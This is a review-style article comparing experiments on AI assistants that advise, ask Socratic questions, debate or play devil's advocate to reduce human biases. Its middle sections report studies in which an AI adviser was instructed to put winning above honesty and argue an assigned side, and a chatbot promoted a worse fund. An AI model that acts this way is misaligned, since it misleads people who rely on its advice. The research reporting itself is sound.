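- **Questions:** people also had to send a message, but this assistant had instructions to reply with open-ended questions instead of solutions. It could name common decision-making traps.

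Most scenarios had two versions that differed in a detail that should not affect the answer, and each person saw only one. The size of the bias is the difference between the answers to the two versions. This is a sound way to measure bias in a group, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds, because nobody answered before talking to the AI.

In the sunk-cost scenario, a volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offers a better room for free. Half of the participants read that the club had paid the full $300, which it could not get back, and the other half read that it had paid only a $30 deposit. The library is the better choice in both versions.

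The second scenario tested outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. A taxi driver chooses a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time over one that makes them late 15% of the time. Half of the participants read that his passenger caught a flight, and the other half read that the passenger missed it. All of them then chose a route for the next trip.

In the anchoring test, people said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000, chosen at random, and then estimated the true number, which is about 9,900. The last bias was the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. Half of them also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription for $125.

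For each group, the table shows the gap between the two versions of each case, including the two trolley cases described earlier. A star marks a gap that differs significantly from the one in the group without AI.

| Gap between the two versions | No AI | Optional advice | Advice | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (points choosing the hotel) | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias (points choosing the worse route) | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
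| Anchoring (median estimate of births) | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
| Decoy (points choosing the online subscription) | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Trolley cases (points approving of the killing) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56* |

Advice greatly reduced three of the four biases but tripled the decoy gap. Questions had no statistically significant effect on any of the four, and their only clear effect was on the trolley cases.

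The assistant's advice probably explains the decoy result. When BIT tried the assistant without the decoy, it sometimes treated the bundle's price as a trick and steered people to the cheap subscription. With the decoy, it correctly pointed out the trick but still recommended the bundle, reasoning that the bundle was better than the decoy. A newer model might not make this mistake. The scenario was also a poor test of debiasing because, contrary to earlier research, the decoy did not make people without AI any more likely to choose the bundle.

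### Did questions help at all?

The gaps for sunk cost and outcome bias look slightly smaller in the group that got questions (24 points instead of 29, and 25 instead of 32). Even if a bigger trial confirmed these differences, they wouldn't necessarily mean that the questions helped. A gap can shrink because people make fewer mistakes in the version meant to trigger the bias, or because they make more mistakes in the other one. The estimates in BIT's regression table let us work out roughly how many people made the worse choice in each version.

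| Share making the worse choice | No AI | Advice | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, after paying a $30 deposit | 23% | 16% | 30% |
| Hotel, after paying the full $300 | 52% | 32% | 53% |
| Worse route, after a smooth trip | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| Worse route, after a missed flight | 65% | 31% | 66% |

(The last two rows assume that the table's label for the two taxi trips is the wrong way round, since its figures otherwise contradict the text of the report.)

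People who got questions did no better in the tempting versions and worse in the others. Advice reduced mistakes in all four cases. It's unclear why questions would make people choose a worse meeting room. Perhaps a question like "What feels like the most important part of this problem to you?" leads people to think of reasons to choose the hotel that they otherwise wouldn't have. Uneven dropout could also be the cause.

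This failure is more informative than the one on anchoring. Someone who doesn't know how many babies are born each day won't find out by examining her assumptions. But the hotel and taxi scenarios gave people all the information they needed, and 11% is less than 15%. If questions help people use information they already have, they should have helped here.

The result still doesn't rule out a useful effect from questions. Given the statistical uncertainty, they might have cut the sunk-cost gap by as much as 14 points, about as much as advice did, or widened it by 3. The evidence that questions help less than advice is stronger for outcome bias, where the largest plausible reduction from questions is 16 points, compared with 22 from advice.

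The assistant's questions may also have been weak. In the quiz experiments by Koriat and colleagues, writing down a reason against one's own answer was what helped. BIT's instructions suggested looking at the problem "from the opposite perspective" as only one of several example approaches, along with imagining a successful outcome and breaking the problem into smaller pieces. A person could therefore have a whole conversation with this assistant without considering why her choice might be wrong.

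### What happened with the trolley cases

People who got questions from the assistant gave more similar verdicts on diverting the train and on pushing the man off the bridge. BIT suggests that the questions made them consider what the two cases have in common.

Almost all of the change came from the bridge case, where approval of pushing the man rose from roughly 14% to 27%. Approval of diverting the train stayed at about 84%. So an assistant that gave no answers apparently changed some people's conclusions on a moral question, moving them toward approval.

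It is less clear that anyone became more consistent. The report's text describes people who saw the train case and then the bridge case, but the regression table compares people by which case came first. If the table is right, the two verdicts come from different people. The assistant's instructions also described only the case on the screen, so it couldn't have compared the two unless the person brought up the other one. The questions may instead have made people less sure of their first reaction to the bridge case, which is usually strong.

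### Do answers change because the AI supplies them?

The simplest reading of the trial is that people's answers improve when the AI tells them the answer. Anchoring fits this reading very well, because the model can state the number of births, which gives people a better number to use without teaching them to resist random ones. Adding up the effects in BIT's main regression gives median estimates of roughly 8,800 for people who got advice after seeing the low number and 9,700 for those who had seen the high one, both close to the true figure of 9,900. A second version of the regression, which includes the fastest respondents, gives about 10,500 and 13,100.

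Two other results support this. The same assistant reduced anchoring less when using it was optional, presumably because many people never asked it for help. In the decoy scenario, the assistant happened to give bad advice, and people's choices moved with the advice and the gap grew.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when people were told it came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

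However, the effect of giving people an answer is hard to separate from the effect of giving them a reason. In the hotel scenario, the assistant explained that the library was better regardless of what the club had already spent. Some people may have understood this and applied it, and others may have picked the library just because the assistant recommended it. The advice was right, so both groups would have chosen the library.

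At the end, BIT gave participants two new problems to solve without the assistant. One was about a choice of gym memberships that included a decoy, and the other was about whether to see a badly reviewed film after buying a ticket. The biases were about as large in all four groups. Someone who had understood the principle in the hotel problem should have been able to apply it to a cinema ticket a few minutes later, so the result suggests that most people had accepted the assistant's answer without learning the principle behind it. Rani and colleagues found the same lack of carry-over with misinformation.

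### Dropout and missing confidence

The share of attentive participants who finished was 94% without AI, 83% with optional advice, 70% with advice and 65% with questions. Most of the dropout therefore came from making people chat, because this slowed them down. The assistant took up to ten seconds to reply, and people in the last two groups needed almost ten minutes in total, compared with six without AI. Those who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income than those who dropped out.

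BIT calculated how the results would change if the people who dropped out would have given the most extreme answers. In that worst case, several effects, including some of the benefits of advice, could shrink substantially or even reverse. The worst case is unlikely for an effect as large as the one on anchoring, but the smaller differences between the groups are less reliable than their significance tests suggest.

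The trial also did not measure confidence. This matters a lot for the assistant that asked questions, because the older experiments suggest that it would leave people's answers about the same but make them less sure of those answers. If the 53% who stayed with the hotel after paying in full had become much more doubtful, the assistant would have done something useful that the trial could not detect.

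### The ChatGPT experiment

In a second experiment with similar results, *GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, 2025), 434 people made decisions in several scenarios, talked to ChatGPT once, and decided again. Some used ChatGPT with its standard instructions, and others used a version with instructions meant to make them reflect. The standard version significantly reduced the effect of biases in every scenario. The reflective version did not reduce it further, although the researchers had expected it to.

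This experiment recorded people's first answers, which BIT's did not. But everyone used some version of ChatGPT, so part of the improvement may have come from deciding a second time. Testing only a single interaction may also put the assistant that asks questions at a disadvantage, because questions help only after the person has thought about them, while a recommendation works immediately. The summary of the results covers decisions but not confidence, so this experiment does not fill the larger trial's gap on confidence.

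Hidden instructions can make a difference. *Experimenting with GenAI*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a survey with a built-in live assistant instructed to counteract particular biases. It reports large effects on biases that are usually hard to shift. An instruction aimed at a particular bias gives the model much more specific guidance than a general request to make people think. The paper also reports that showing people screenshots of AI advice can overstate its effect compared with letting them chat, which is a reason to prefer experiments with a working assistant.

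### Questions that contain a hint

The best-known evidence in favour of asking questions is *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some people got no feedback, some got an explanation from an AI that was always correct, and some got the same kind of information phrased as a question. Those who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups.

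These questions were very different from the ones in BIT's trial. In the earlier example of the Moldovan law that supposedly reduced crime, an explanation would be that the argument is weak because there is nothing to compare the fall in crime with. A question based on the same information might be, "How much did crime fall in countries without such a law?" Anybody who tries to answer it will probably notice the flaw. BIT's question, "What are we assuming is true here from the start?", leaves people to find the flaw on their own.

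The AI in this experiment supplied most of the answer and left the last step to the person. This may combine the strengths of both designs, but it depends on the AI correctly identifying the flaw in the argument. If the AI got the flaw wrong, its questions would be misleading, and people might be less suspicious of a leading question than of an open recommendation. The experiment could not test this because its AI was never wrong.

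### Socratic assistants when the AI is wrong

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Socratic assistant protects people from bad AI advice. The researchers asked 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction (stretching the spine) helps with low back pain. One group used an ordinary search engine. A second group also saw, above the search results, an AI-written summary that the researchers had rigged to give the wrong answer. A third group saw the same wrong summary and could chat with an assistant that taught ways to check sources but refused to answer the medical question.

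| What people used | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 7) | Opened at least one search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 65.9% | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| Search and wrong summary | 43.2% | 5.27 | 64.2% |
| Search, wrong summary and Socratic assistant | 52.2% | 5.08 | 42.4% |

The assistant may have undone some of the damage, but a nine-point difference could easily be chance in groups of 81 and 92 people. Bink and colleagues write that people with the assistant did as well as those with search only, because the difference between these groups was not significant by their strict standard. That is too generous to the assistant. Accuracy was almost 14 points higher in the search-only group, and that difference would have been significant at the usual 5% threshold.

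The trial did measure confidence and found no significant differences. The researchers suggest that the slightly lower average in the third group reflects a more accurate view of how hard the question was. That would be the benefit the other trials could not detect, but a difference of a quarter of a step on a seven-step scale is weak evidence for it. The averages also don't show whether people who were wrong lost more confidence than people who were right.

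One reason for the disappointing result is that talking about checking sources took the place of checking them. Almost everyone in the third group used the assistant, usually before searching, for an average of about three minutes in a study that the researchers expected to take seven. Fewer than half of them then opened a search result. Across all groups, people who opened at least one were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% of those who opened none. (More careful people may simply open more results, so the clicking itself may not explain the whole difference.)

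The search results weren't very reliable either. About twice as many gave only a "yes" as gave only a "no", although the correct answer to two of the three questions was "no". Of people's first clicks, 56% went to results that gave only a "yes", about 2% to results that gave only a "no", and the rest to results that gave both answers or neither. An assistant that sends people to find their own evidence can't help much if a lot of what they find is wrong.

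Many users disliked the questions. One complained that the assistant "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Some gave up after one message, when they learned that the assistant would not answer. Others said it had made them think or question themselves. This feedback is encouraging, but people can feel they have thought harder without reaching a better answer.

### Socratic assistants on political questions

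Assistants that only ask questions have done better on issues with no correct answer. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 people in the US who were about to discuss a policy in groups of three. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

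Before the discussion, one group spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about the main reason for their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might argue. It was instructed not to take a side or push people towards moderate views, though it could bring up one competing consideration. A second group wrote about the same three questions for the same length of time, without AI. A third group watched an unrelated video.

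This design separates the effect of the questions from the effect of talking about them. Of the people who talked to the AI, 13.8% moved between supporting, opposing and being neutral before the discussion began, compared with 7.4% of those who wrote alone and 6.4% of those who watched the video. The questions alone therefore had very little effect, and talking about them with the AI roughly doubled the share of people who changed position.

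Writing alone also made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did, even though the writers rated their understanding of the policy lower. Li and colleagues attribute the more extreme positions to people's tendency to collect arguments for their own side when nobody is there to object. People who talked to the AI reported slightly more empathy with opponents than the writers did, and a slightly better understanding of opponents' reasons.

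Despite the extra changes of position, people in all three groups had moved by about the same amount after ten minutes of discussion, an average of about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI seems to have brought forward changes that talking to other people would have caused anyway. This suggests that it wasn't steering anybody, as does the average direction of change, which was the same in all three groups. Someone with nobody to discuss the question with might not change position at all without the AI, but the trial did not test this.

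The researchers asked people how certain they were only after the reflection stage, because asking earlier might itself have made them reflect. The trial therefore can't show how much each person's certainty changed. After the discussion, the groups still differed significantly in how well they thought they understood the policy, how prepared they felt and how much empathy they had, but not in how certain they were.

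*Beyond argumentation* compared an AI that held a Socratic dialogue with people about abortion, handguns and voter identification with an AI that only corrected their grammar. After the dialogue, people with extreme positions became more moderate and gave more money to causes on the other side. The effect was concentrated among people who were not very confident to begin with. It came about because people considered other perspectives more, and the quality of their arguments did not improve. If this holds more widely, asking questions will have the least effect on people who are certain and wrong, even though they have the greatest need for debiasing.

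*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) tested an AI that helps people think through personal decisions and measured the language they used while reflecting. Participants did not have to reach a decision, so the study cannot show whether the assistant changed their conclusions.

### Choosing between the two designs

Giving advice is a better choice than asking questions when a problem has a correct answer, the AI usually knows it, and the person only needs to get this one decision right. Advice reduced three of the four biases in BIT's trial and every bias that Wyszynski and colleagues tested, while asking questions was much less effective.

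The more harm an AI's wrong advice does, the more reliable the AI has to be. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, good advice raised correct choices by about 20 points and bad advice lowered them by about 30. At those rates, an adviser that is right 60% of the time has no net benefit (0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30), and one that is right 90% of the time adds about 15 points. Current models are right far more than 60% of the time on many everyday questions, but they may not be on the questions where people most want help. An owner who profits from a particular answer can also deliberately make an adviser less reliable than that.

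Asking questions makes more sense than advising when there is no answer to give, as with a moral or political issue, or when the developer has good reason not to influence which side people take. Almost all the evidence that asking changes conclusions comes from such issues. Asking also takes more of people's time and patience, and general questions seem much less useful than specific ones. A developer who wants a Socratic assistant should at least have it ask for the strongest reason against the person's current answer, since that form of self-questioning has the best record.

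A third option is to give advice built around the person's likely mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) had people choose the best exercise for fictional characters, first five times alone, then 14 times with or without an AI, and finally five more times alone. Some versions of the AI explained only why their own choice was good. Others explained why it was better than the one the person would probably have picked, and these improved people's later unaided choices more. The last test came straight after the practice and used the same kind of task, so it is weak evidence of lasting skill. But it does show that an assistant can give its answer and still teach people something, which neither design in BIT's trial did.

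## Arguments for both sides and devil's advocates

An AI assistant can give advice, which usually means arguing for one answer, or it can only ask questions, without arguing for any answer. It can also argue against an answer, which some people in the quiz experiments by Koriat and colleagues found hard to do themselves.

Researchers have tried three set-ups. In one, people read an AI's argument for each possible answer before they question the AI. In another, two AIs debate and a person judges which is right. In the third, a bot joins a discussion as a devil's advocate and argues against whatever view the group or its AI adviser favours.

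Many of these researchers want to know whether people can check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. Their experiments also show what happens to people's answers and confidence when an AI presents the other side.

### An argument for each answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got one question on each subject, and every question had two possible answers. The experiment had four steps for each question:

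1. The person chose an answer alone and gave the probability that it was right.
2. A random half of the people read two arguments from the AI, one for each answer.
3. Everybody questioned the AI freely. People typically spent about seven minutes on a question.
4. Everybody answered again and gave a new probability.

The AI was a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2023. The researchers told people it was usually but not always right. They had tested it on every question beforehand and chose the questions so that each person got three it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly.

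On their own, people got 55% of the questions right, which is little better than guessing. After talking to the AI, they got 73% right if they had read both arguments and 69% if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone got 75% right, so people in either group would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

The arguments did make people trust the AI less. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a person gives to an answer. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% is a much bigger move than from 50% to 59%, because it takes much stronger evidence to justify. People who read both arguments moved towards the AI's original answer by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for those who did not. Someone who starts at 50% would end at about 74% after the smaller move and 83% after the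 larger one.

Less trust is useful when the AI is wrong. On the questions the AI answered wrongly, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests. The overall gain was small because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a gain of 16 points on those would add only four points to overall accuracy. The groups did differ by four points, but the experiment was too small to tell that difference apart from chance.

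Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations behind those correct answers. In 20 of them, the AI gave the correct answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from different things it told them, or both. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses. People can't catch contradictions when the AI is wrong but consistent, and newer models contradict themselves less than GPT-3.5 did. The method that worked best in this experiment may therefore have lost the most effectiveness since.

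The Brier scores, by contrast, were significantly higher, and so worse, for people who had read both arguments (0.376 against 0.329). Both figures look too high for the formula given earlier. Under that formula, somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a group that is right 73% of the time scores only 0.27 even if everyone is completely certain of every answer. The researchers probably used the other common version of the score, which adds the squared errors for both possible answers and so is twice as large. Halved, the scores are 0.188 and 0.165, which are plausible for people who are right about 70% of the time.

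Recchia and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the AI was usually right, so people who trusted it more scored better. This probably explains part of it, but the averages don't quite fit. A person who ends at 74% matches the AI's accuracy almost exactly, while one who ends at 83% is overconfident. The gap must therefore also depend on how confidence varied from person to person. Perhaps some people found the argument for the wrong answer very convincing.

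### Looking for evidence after seeing the AI's answer

People in that experiment could not look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 UK freelancers more time, more money and internet access. Each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They set a slider to show how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and set the slider again. Then they searched online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and set it a last time. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and people again knew it sometimes made mistakes.

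In this study, a randomly chosen half of the participants got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its work. No participant read an argument for the other answer.

Doing research to check GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. The research still had some use, because people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

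*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, includes comments from some of these people explaining why their confidence in a wrong answer had gone up. One had found nothing that disputed the AI and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have turned up any that existed. A person with no legal training who spends 20 minutes reading about hearsay may well miss the exception that decides the case, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that the AI is right.

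The list of research questions did not make people more accurate. Those who had it got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for those who did not. The list lowered people's confidence in GPT-4's answer when the answer was right and did not change it when the answer was wrong, which is the opposite of what a debiasing aid should do. Poor questions were part of the reason. Experts reviewed the lists for the problems GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

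Research raised the later participants' confidence in GPT-4's mistakes even though they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They also got 73% right on average, but their results varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answer, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of those 106. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. Still, seeing the AI's answer seems to have pulled people's accuracy towards the AI's, helping the weakest participants and holding back the best.

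### Two AIs and a judge

In an AI debate, the person hears each side answer the other. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose when an opponent is looking for its weak points. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on a subject on which people already had strong views. They chose 68 judges from 650 people in the US who had answered a survey about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

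The judges read claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness" and said whether each was true and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then debated the claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. The judge could question either copy after each round, and gave a final answer and confidence rating at the end.

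For comparison, the judges also took part in sessions with a single adviser, a copy of GPT-4o that argued for its side over three rounds and answered the judge's questions. The researchers assigned its side at random and instructed it to put winning above complete honesty. They gave the AIs both reliable and unreliable sources to quote from, but the judges could not look at the sources themselves.

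Each set-up produced 448 usable sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes each. The arrows run from the judges' first answers to their final ones.

| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Brier score | 0.266 → 0.335 | 0.272 → 0.231 |

Debate improved both accuracy and the Brier score. The single adviser left accuracy about the same and made the Brier score much worse.

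The formula from the earlier worked example can roughly separate the change due to people's answers from the change due to their confidence. After the debates, the part of the score that depends only on accuracy, *a*(1 − *a*), fell by 0.023, a little over half of the total improvement of 0.041. Debate therefore seems to have improved people's answers and also made their confidence fit those answers better. With the single adviser, the same part rose by only 0.003 out of a total rise of 0.069, so almost all of the damage was to confidence.

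The transitions show where the better answers came from. Each column adds up to about 100% of that group's sessions. Some of the figures follow from the published accuracy and the share of judges who changed their answer.

| Transition | Mainstream, adviser | Mainstream, debate | Sceptics, adviser | Sceptics, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 40.5% | 55.6% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Right to wrong | 22.9% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
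| Wrong to right | 15.4% | 15.5% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Wrong to wrong | 21.1% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

The whole advantage of debate over the single adviser was that fewer judges gave up a right answer. In a debate, a second AI could reply when the other made a misleading case. Judges with mainstream views went from wrong to right about equally often in both set-ups, and sceptics did so slightly less often after a debate.

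Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy was 15 points higher after a debate than after a session with the adviser. Among sceptics, it was about five points higher, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups could also be chance, so these results don't show that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

Debate was less good at reaching people who were sure of a mistake. Among judges who started out wrong with a confidence of 40% or less, 62% had the right answer after the debate. Among those who started out wrong with a confidence of 70% or more, only 33% did. Judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong also became more confident, by about 10 points after a debate and 20 points after talking to the adviser. (Comparisons within a single transition can mislead, as explained earlier, but a rise in both set-ups is not encouraging.)

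The experiment also has a serious design problem. Everyone did the adviser sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more practised judges, and probably better ones. Judges' first answers were about as accurate in both set-ups, so the debate judges apparently did not know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. The experiment also had no group that judged each claim twice without AI, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from thinking about the claim again.

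### Why debate looked better than two-sided arguments

Rahman and colleagues found that hearing both sides led to clearly better answers than hearing one, but Recchia and colleagues found no reliable overall benefit. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams compared hearing both sides with very different advisers.

The single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment was easy to outperform because the researchers assigned its side at random, and it was right in 218 of its 448 sessions, or 49%. The AI in the experiment with legal and medical questions chose its own answers and was right 75% of the time.

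We can estimate from the published figures how a better adviser would have done. In the COVID-19 experiment, 84% of the judges' final answers were right when the adviser was right, and 37% were right when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, judges with an adviser that was right 70% of the time would have been right about 70% of the time, as they were with the debates. Their accuracy would have risen to about 72% with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, and to about 82% with one that was right 95% of the time. Judges who learned that their adviser was usually right would probably follow it more often, which would raise these figures but also make its remaining mistakes more harmful.

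The two results are fairly consistent. In both experiments, hearing the other side protected people against an AI that was wrong. This protection helps a lot when the AI is wrong half the time and much less when it is wrong a quarter of the time. On a question the AI would almost certainly get right, half of a debate is spent on the wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with human judges had also found that debate beats a single adviser, but in those too the adviser was right only half the time. They knew of no published test in which people judging a debate, or using any similar method, had done better than people advised by a leading model that picked its own side.

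Other differences between the experiments may have mattered. The debaters answered each other and took questions over three rounds, while the people with legal and medical questions read one argument for each side and then talked to a single AI, which they knew was usually right. A judge can learn from how a debater handles an objection, which two separate arguments don't show. The COVID-19 judges also knew more to begin with, since their first answers were right over 60% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about Lojban has little basis for choosing between two arguments about its grammar.

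Nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. It would randomly assign people to a debate, a pair of written arguments, or an adviser that picks its own side, and use the same questions and model in all three groups.

### Devil's advocates in groups

A devil's advocate argues only one side, and which side depends on what other people think. In human groups, someone takes on this role so that the rest don't settle on an answer too quickly. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5.

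Participants worked in 120 small groups, usually of three people, to predict whether real criminal defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each member read a defendant's profile and made a prediction alone. Then everyone saw a prediction from a separate AI model, discussed the case in a chat window, and made a final prediction. The majority's view counted as the group's decision, and the group earned a bonus if that decision was right.

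Chiang and colleagues deliberately made the prediction model unreliable for some defendants by training it without any data on Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. A good devil's advocate should help a group notice when not to follow such a model.

Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the others had one of four versions of a bot. The bot attacked either the majority's first opinion or the model's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent, or took part in the whole discussion. For each message, the active versions checked whether the writer was analysing the case and, if so, whether the writer agreed with the view the bot was supposed to attack. If both were true, the bot wrote a sentence or two challenging the writer's reasoning.

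Of the four versions, only the active bot that attacked the model's prediction made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale, or very roughly half an extra correct prediction out of eight. The evidence for this gain is thin, because the p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with four versions tested there was a fair chance that at least one would pass by luck.

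The details don't support the intended explanation either. None of the bots significantly reduced how often groups followed the model when it was wrong. The gain from the active bot came mainly from ordinary cases, not those the model had never learned to handle. The bot had only the model's predictions and no information about how the researchers had trained the model, so it couldn't tell groups which predictions to distrust and objected to correct ones as readily as wrong ones.

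The bots that attacked the majority's opinion had no significant effect on accuracy. Some of their objections were weak, because they repeated earlier points or asked for information that nobody in the group had. One participant told the others to "Let the devil dance by its own". A current model would probably argue much better than GPT-3.5 did, so this part of the result may be out of date.

The experiment asked people afterwards how well they thought they had done, but it did not measure their confidence in each prediction. Members of the most accurate groups gave themselves the lowest ratings. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' contributions at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups without a bot. Their discussions were almost 200 words longer, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant arguing made people uncomfortable. A team that chose its devil's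 advocate by asking members how the meeting had gone might well reject the one that led to the most accurate predictions.

An AI devil's advocate may also help people who find it hard to speak up. In 2025, Lee and colleagues tested one in groups of four, each with one junior and three senior members. People were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when the AI took part, and the junior members benefited most. The defendant experiment shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, but the group benefits if a junior member who knows something important feels able to say it.

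### Assigned and sincere dissent

Long before language models, psychologists asked whether a person who plays devil's advocate is as useful as one who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth's research on dissent is the best-known work on this. Chiang and colleagues summarise the literature as finding that dissent is most powerful when it is authentic, and that authentic dissent is hard to imitate. An assigned devil's advocate tends to offer less creative and less persuasive arguments. The role can also be unpleasant, because people worry that the group will reject them.

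Chiang and colleagues hoped that a bot would avoid both problems. It clearly avoids the second, since a bot has no standing in the group to lose, but it may not avoid the first. The researchers instructed the bot to disagree and told the groups that it was a devil's advocate. Everybody knew it would have said the opposite if the majority had gone the other way, so its disagreement was no evidence that the majority was wrong.

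If a colleague who has read the same file sincerely disagrees with you, her disagreement is itself a reason to think you may have missed something, even before she explains it. An assigned opponent can help only through the quality of its arguments. This may be why the bots that argued against the majority achieved so little with a weak model, and it suggests that a stronger model would do better. An AI that forms its own view and says so when it disagrees would be closer to a sincere dissenter, but it would then be an adviser, and people might just defer to it.

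Like devil's advocates, the debaters in the COVID-19 experiment did not choose their sides, but they seem to have helped. This may be because the judge of a debate can compare the two cases without having to treat anyone's disagreement as evidence.

### What disagreement does to confidence

An AI devil's advocate may not even make people less confident. In a 2026 Michigan study of 482 people, participants became more confident when an AI agreed with them but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. This doesn't prove that disagreement has no effect. But if agreement really does raise confidence more than disagreement lowers it, an AI that agreed and disagreed equally often would make people more confident on average without giving them any new information.

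Other experiments show that an AI can change people's minds when it argues at length. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening, with a language model instructed to argue the opposite of whatever they first said. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed it was a person. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their views more.

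The reason seems to be that people saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, they rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a bot as a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate is supposed to make people test their view by defending it, but these people changed their view partly because they defended it less.

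In the defendant experiment, by contrast, groups wrote more when they had the active bot that attacked the model's prediction. Those people had each other to argue with and a bonus for getting the answer right. A person alone with a chatbot has neither, so results from groups may not apply.

The best available figures on how people respond when an AI opposes them one-on-one come from the adviser sessions in the COVID-19 experiment. Random assignment of sides put the adviser against the judge's first answer in 223 sessions, and the judge switched in 60% of them, compared with 14% of the sessions where the adviser supported the first answer. The judges were somewhat able to tell good objections from bad ones. They gave up a wrong answer in 75% of the sessions where the adviser opposed it, compared with 51% when the adviser opposed a right answer.

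Even so, the judges who faced the opposition went from 62.8% right to 58.7%, because they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If people switch at the same rates, a bot that attacks every first answer does more harm than good when more than about 60% of those answers are right. A designer could reduce the harm by having the bot also make the best case for the person's own answer, or object only when it has found a mistake.

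## Showing the reasoning as a map or a trace

In a long discussion, it is easy to lose track of which reply answers which objection. An argument map is a diagram that makes this clear. Each box holds one claim, and each arrow shows that a claim supports or opposes another. Here is a small map of the hotel decision from BIT's trial, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Conclusion: The club should meet at the library.
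  - Support: The library's room is better than the hotel's.
  - Support: The library's room is free.
  - Objection: The club has already paid $300 for the hotel.
    - Reply: The club can't get the $300 back, wherever it meets.

Putting the reply directly below the objection makes it harder to keep treating the $300 as a reason to choose the hotel. Someone who still disagrees can see where to add her own objection, for example that the library is hard to reach. But the map doesn't show how much each claim matters, so two people can accept every claim on it and still disagree about the conclusion.

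People can draw these maps themselves, which requires them to do the reasoning, or an AI can draw one to support its answer. Many AI systems can also show a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while it works on a problem, before it answers. People who read an AI's map or trace only have to check the reasoning.

### Learning to draw argument maps

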